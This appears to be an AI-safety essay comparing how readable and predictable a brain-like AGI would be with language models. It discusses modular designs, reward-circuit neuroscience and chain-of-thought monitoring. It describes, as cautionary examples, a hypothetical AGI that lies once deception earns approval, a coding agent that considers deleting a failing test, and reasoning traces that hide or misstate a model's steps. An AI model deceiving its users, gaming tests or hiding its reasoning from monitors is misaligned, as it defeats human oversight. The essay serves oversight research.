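Some design choices guarantee a property of a world model whatever the system learns, so people may not need to read the model to know something about it. For example, designers could keep any information about rewards from reaching the part of an AGI that forecasts whether a bridge will stand. Its forecast then couldn't depend on which answer would be rewarded, even if nobody knew what its units represented. Mineault and colleagues make a related case for building AI from separate modules for abilities such as perception, memory and decision-making. If the modules had clear interfaces, people could check each one independently and monitor what passed between them.

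Such guarantees depend on the modules actually being separate. In MiCRo, for example, attention lets information pass between the experts. It is also much easier to guarantee where information goes than what it means. A designer can prove that a module receives no reward signal, but that doesn't prove that the entry the system treats as "honest" corresponds to honesty. Byrnes gives his highest priority to proving anything at all about what the entries in a learned world model mean, and says he doesn't know how to do it.

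A brain-like AGI could still be easier to study than a large language model, because it might organise its world model around human concepts. If it learned by seeing and handling objects, as children do, it might form separate concepts of a cup, its handle and the drink inside. This is plausible for everyday objects but less so for the new concepts that Byrnes expects an AGI to invent, which may be the ones people most need to understand.

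Designers can also bring a network's concepts closer to human ones without copying the brain. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which people judged which images in a set of three were most alike. The researchers trained a teacher model on these judgments, used it to generate many more, and then adjusted existing vision models to match them. The adjusted models organised images more as people do and performed better on unfamiliar ones. The improvement came from information about human judgments, which engineers can give to a conventional network.

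Byrnes also suggests a huge public world model with human-labelled entries, which researchers could use to help interpret an AGI's own model. He is only moderately hopeful, and thinks there may be a 50% chance that AGI programmers wouldn't use even an excellent public model, or that it would help little more than a mediocre one.

### The case for mapping the steering subsystem

The Asterisk essay focuses on the part that people might be able to write. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but know much less about which training signals to use. If neuroscientists could find the signals that make people want to help each other, designers might adapt them for an AGI. One way to look for them would be to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has already identified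 circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

This research would help people predict an AGI more than read it. Researchers who understood its drives well could tell what it would tend to want, but not how it would pursue those things or what its learned concepts meant. Any system that learns from rewards can have readable reward code, so neuroscience would mainly contribute ideas about what to put in that code.

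Byrnes says the work would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years to produce results. Even a complete understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a system far more intelligent than people. The proposal also depends on AGI having this kind of architecture. Byrnes thinks language models won't scale to general intelligence, but he concedes that if he is wrong, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

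### What the NeuroAI roadmap expects

In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. Five of them bear most directly on whether people could read or predict an AGI:

| Proposal | What it might improve | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Reading a network | AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful methods |
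| Build better cognitive architectures | Reading and checking separate modules | New programming languages, large datasets and a lot of computation |
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Stability when inputs change | Large recordings from many neurons |
| Infer the brain's reward functions | Predicting what a system will want | Different reward functions can fit the same data |
| Adjust AI systems using brain data | Human-like behaviour on new inputs | Noisy data that are slow to collect |

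The other proposals are to simulate whole animals with their bodies, to simulate brains in biophysical detail, and to train AI through stages modelled on evolution.

In the part of their roadmap most relevant to readable architectures, Mineault and colleagues recommend building modular, sparse and spatially embedded models that are "transparent by design". They list this as an opportunity and report no test of it. They note that brains may be easier to interpret where neurons with similar responses sit together, but caution that modules can also develop in otherwise ordinary networks. Han and colleagues later found specialised neurons in conventional language models, which supports that caution.

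Reward functions are hard to infer because behaviour usually has more than one possible explanation. If a woman carries an umbrella every day, she may dislike getting wet, expect rain or like the umbrella. Researchers typically use inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible, but they usually have to assume how rational the person is. Mineault and colleagues add that human rewards change over a lifetime and depend on the body's state. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once a person is no longer thirsty.

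Brain recordings could help scientists choose between explanations, but there isn't enough data. The number of neurons they can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The roadmap puts the doubling time for AI computing power at 6 to 10 months. At those rates, AI computing power would grow by a factor of roughly 75 to 1,350 in the time it takes the number of neurons recorded with electrodes to double. Even the visual area V1 remains poorly understood in some respects. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that nobody knew what 85% of it was doing.

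Training AI models on brain data has produced mixed results so far. Speech models became better at tasks involving meaning after researchers trained them to match brain scans of people listening to stories. Another group trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, possibly because they had too little data. The moral result matters more for an AGI, since people would want to predict what it would do when its instructions didn't settle a question.

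Part of the roadmap's case for human-like cognitive architectures has also weakened. Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC puzzles as a task on which people still clearly outperformed AI. Leading conventional models now solve nearly all of the original set, ARC-AGI-1. They may not solve the puzzles as people do, but performance on this set no longer supports the claim that AI needs a more human-like design.

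### Can people predict an AGI by treating it as a kind of person?

People predict each other without reading brains, and they might be able to predict a sufficiently human-like AGI the same way. Jilk and colleagues argued in 2017 that reasoning from human psychology is appropriate and even crucial for neuromorphic AGI, which imitates the essential computations of human thought. They did not extend this argument to other kinds of AGI. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they preferred neuromorphic designs because people could use their extensive knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk recommends making an AGI brain-like throughout and raising it much like a child in a caring environment. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that expectations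 about AGI safety should draw much more on animals and people, the only general intelligences we know.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered borrowing some principles from the brain the most dangerous of three routes to AGI, as reported by Eth (2017) in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. The other two were programming AGI from the ground up and emulating a particular person's whole brain. He thought a partly brain-like system would be messier than one programmed from the ground up, and so harder to align with chosen values. It might also lack safeguards such as compassion, which an emulation would inherit from the person. Eth plots safety against likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve, in which safety first falls and then rises steeply as the system approaches a full copy. The curve illustrates the argument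 and isn't based on measurements.

Predictability might follow a similar curve, because a partial resemblance to humans could make people more confident in their predictions without making the predictions more accurate. Suppose an AGI has a human-like desire for approval but no discomfort about deceiving people. It might seem like an eager colleague for months, leading users to trust their intuitions about it, and then lie as soon as a lie would earn more approval than the truth. Users would be less likely to rely on those intuitions with a system that seemed completely alien.

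Jilk and colleagues respond to the worry about missing safeguards by saying that it will be hard to prove properties of any kind of AGI. This is a reasonable answer to someone who demands a proof only for neuromorphic systems. But Bostrom is concerned with which system is riskier, and one can be riskier than another even if nobody can prove that either is safe.

A complete copy wouldn't remove the problem, because people are not reliably safe. Mineault and colleagues mention war, bias and favouritism, and recommend copying only selected human properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That may avoid some human faults, but it produces the kind of partial copy that worried Bostrom. Designers would have to choose the right properties, and it is hard to know which human traits depend on each other.

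One of Jilk's co-authors has since come to doubt that reasoning from human psychology is enough to align even a fairly human-like AGI. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people often behave badly without society to keep them in check. But the same co-author argues, in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, that agents built on language models are more human-like than the AI described in older theories. If so, human psychology may offer some guidance about systems not modelled on the brain.

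### The readable reasoning that language models already have

The case for a brain-like AGI also depends on what it would replace. Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer or act. For example, a programming agent repairing software that fails a test might write that deleting the test would be easier. A person or a monitoring program can read this and stop the agent before it deletes anything. The text gives people some insight into the model's reasoning and helps them predict its next action, without requiring them to interpret individual units.

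The written steps are an incomplete record. Claude's J-space, for example, can carry intermediate steps that the model never writes down. A model could also write a plausible explanation that had little effect on its answer. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its models' reasoning has become harder to monitor, so this advantage may not last.

A brain-like AGI might do much of its planning inside its world model, without words. BDH-CQ already solves its puzzles without writing out any reasoning. An AGI that had learned to speak could describe its thoughts when asked, but its resemblance to people wouldn't guarantee that the descriptions were accurate. Mineault and colleagues note that people find it hard to explain how they avoid an accident while driving or sense what is happening in a social situation. A system that thought in a similar way might have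 similar difficulty.

Developers who adopted such a design for its short reward code could therefore lose the written plans that people can now monitor. A written plan is usually more useful than a list of drives for predicting an agent's next action, if the agent follows the plan.
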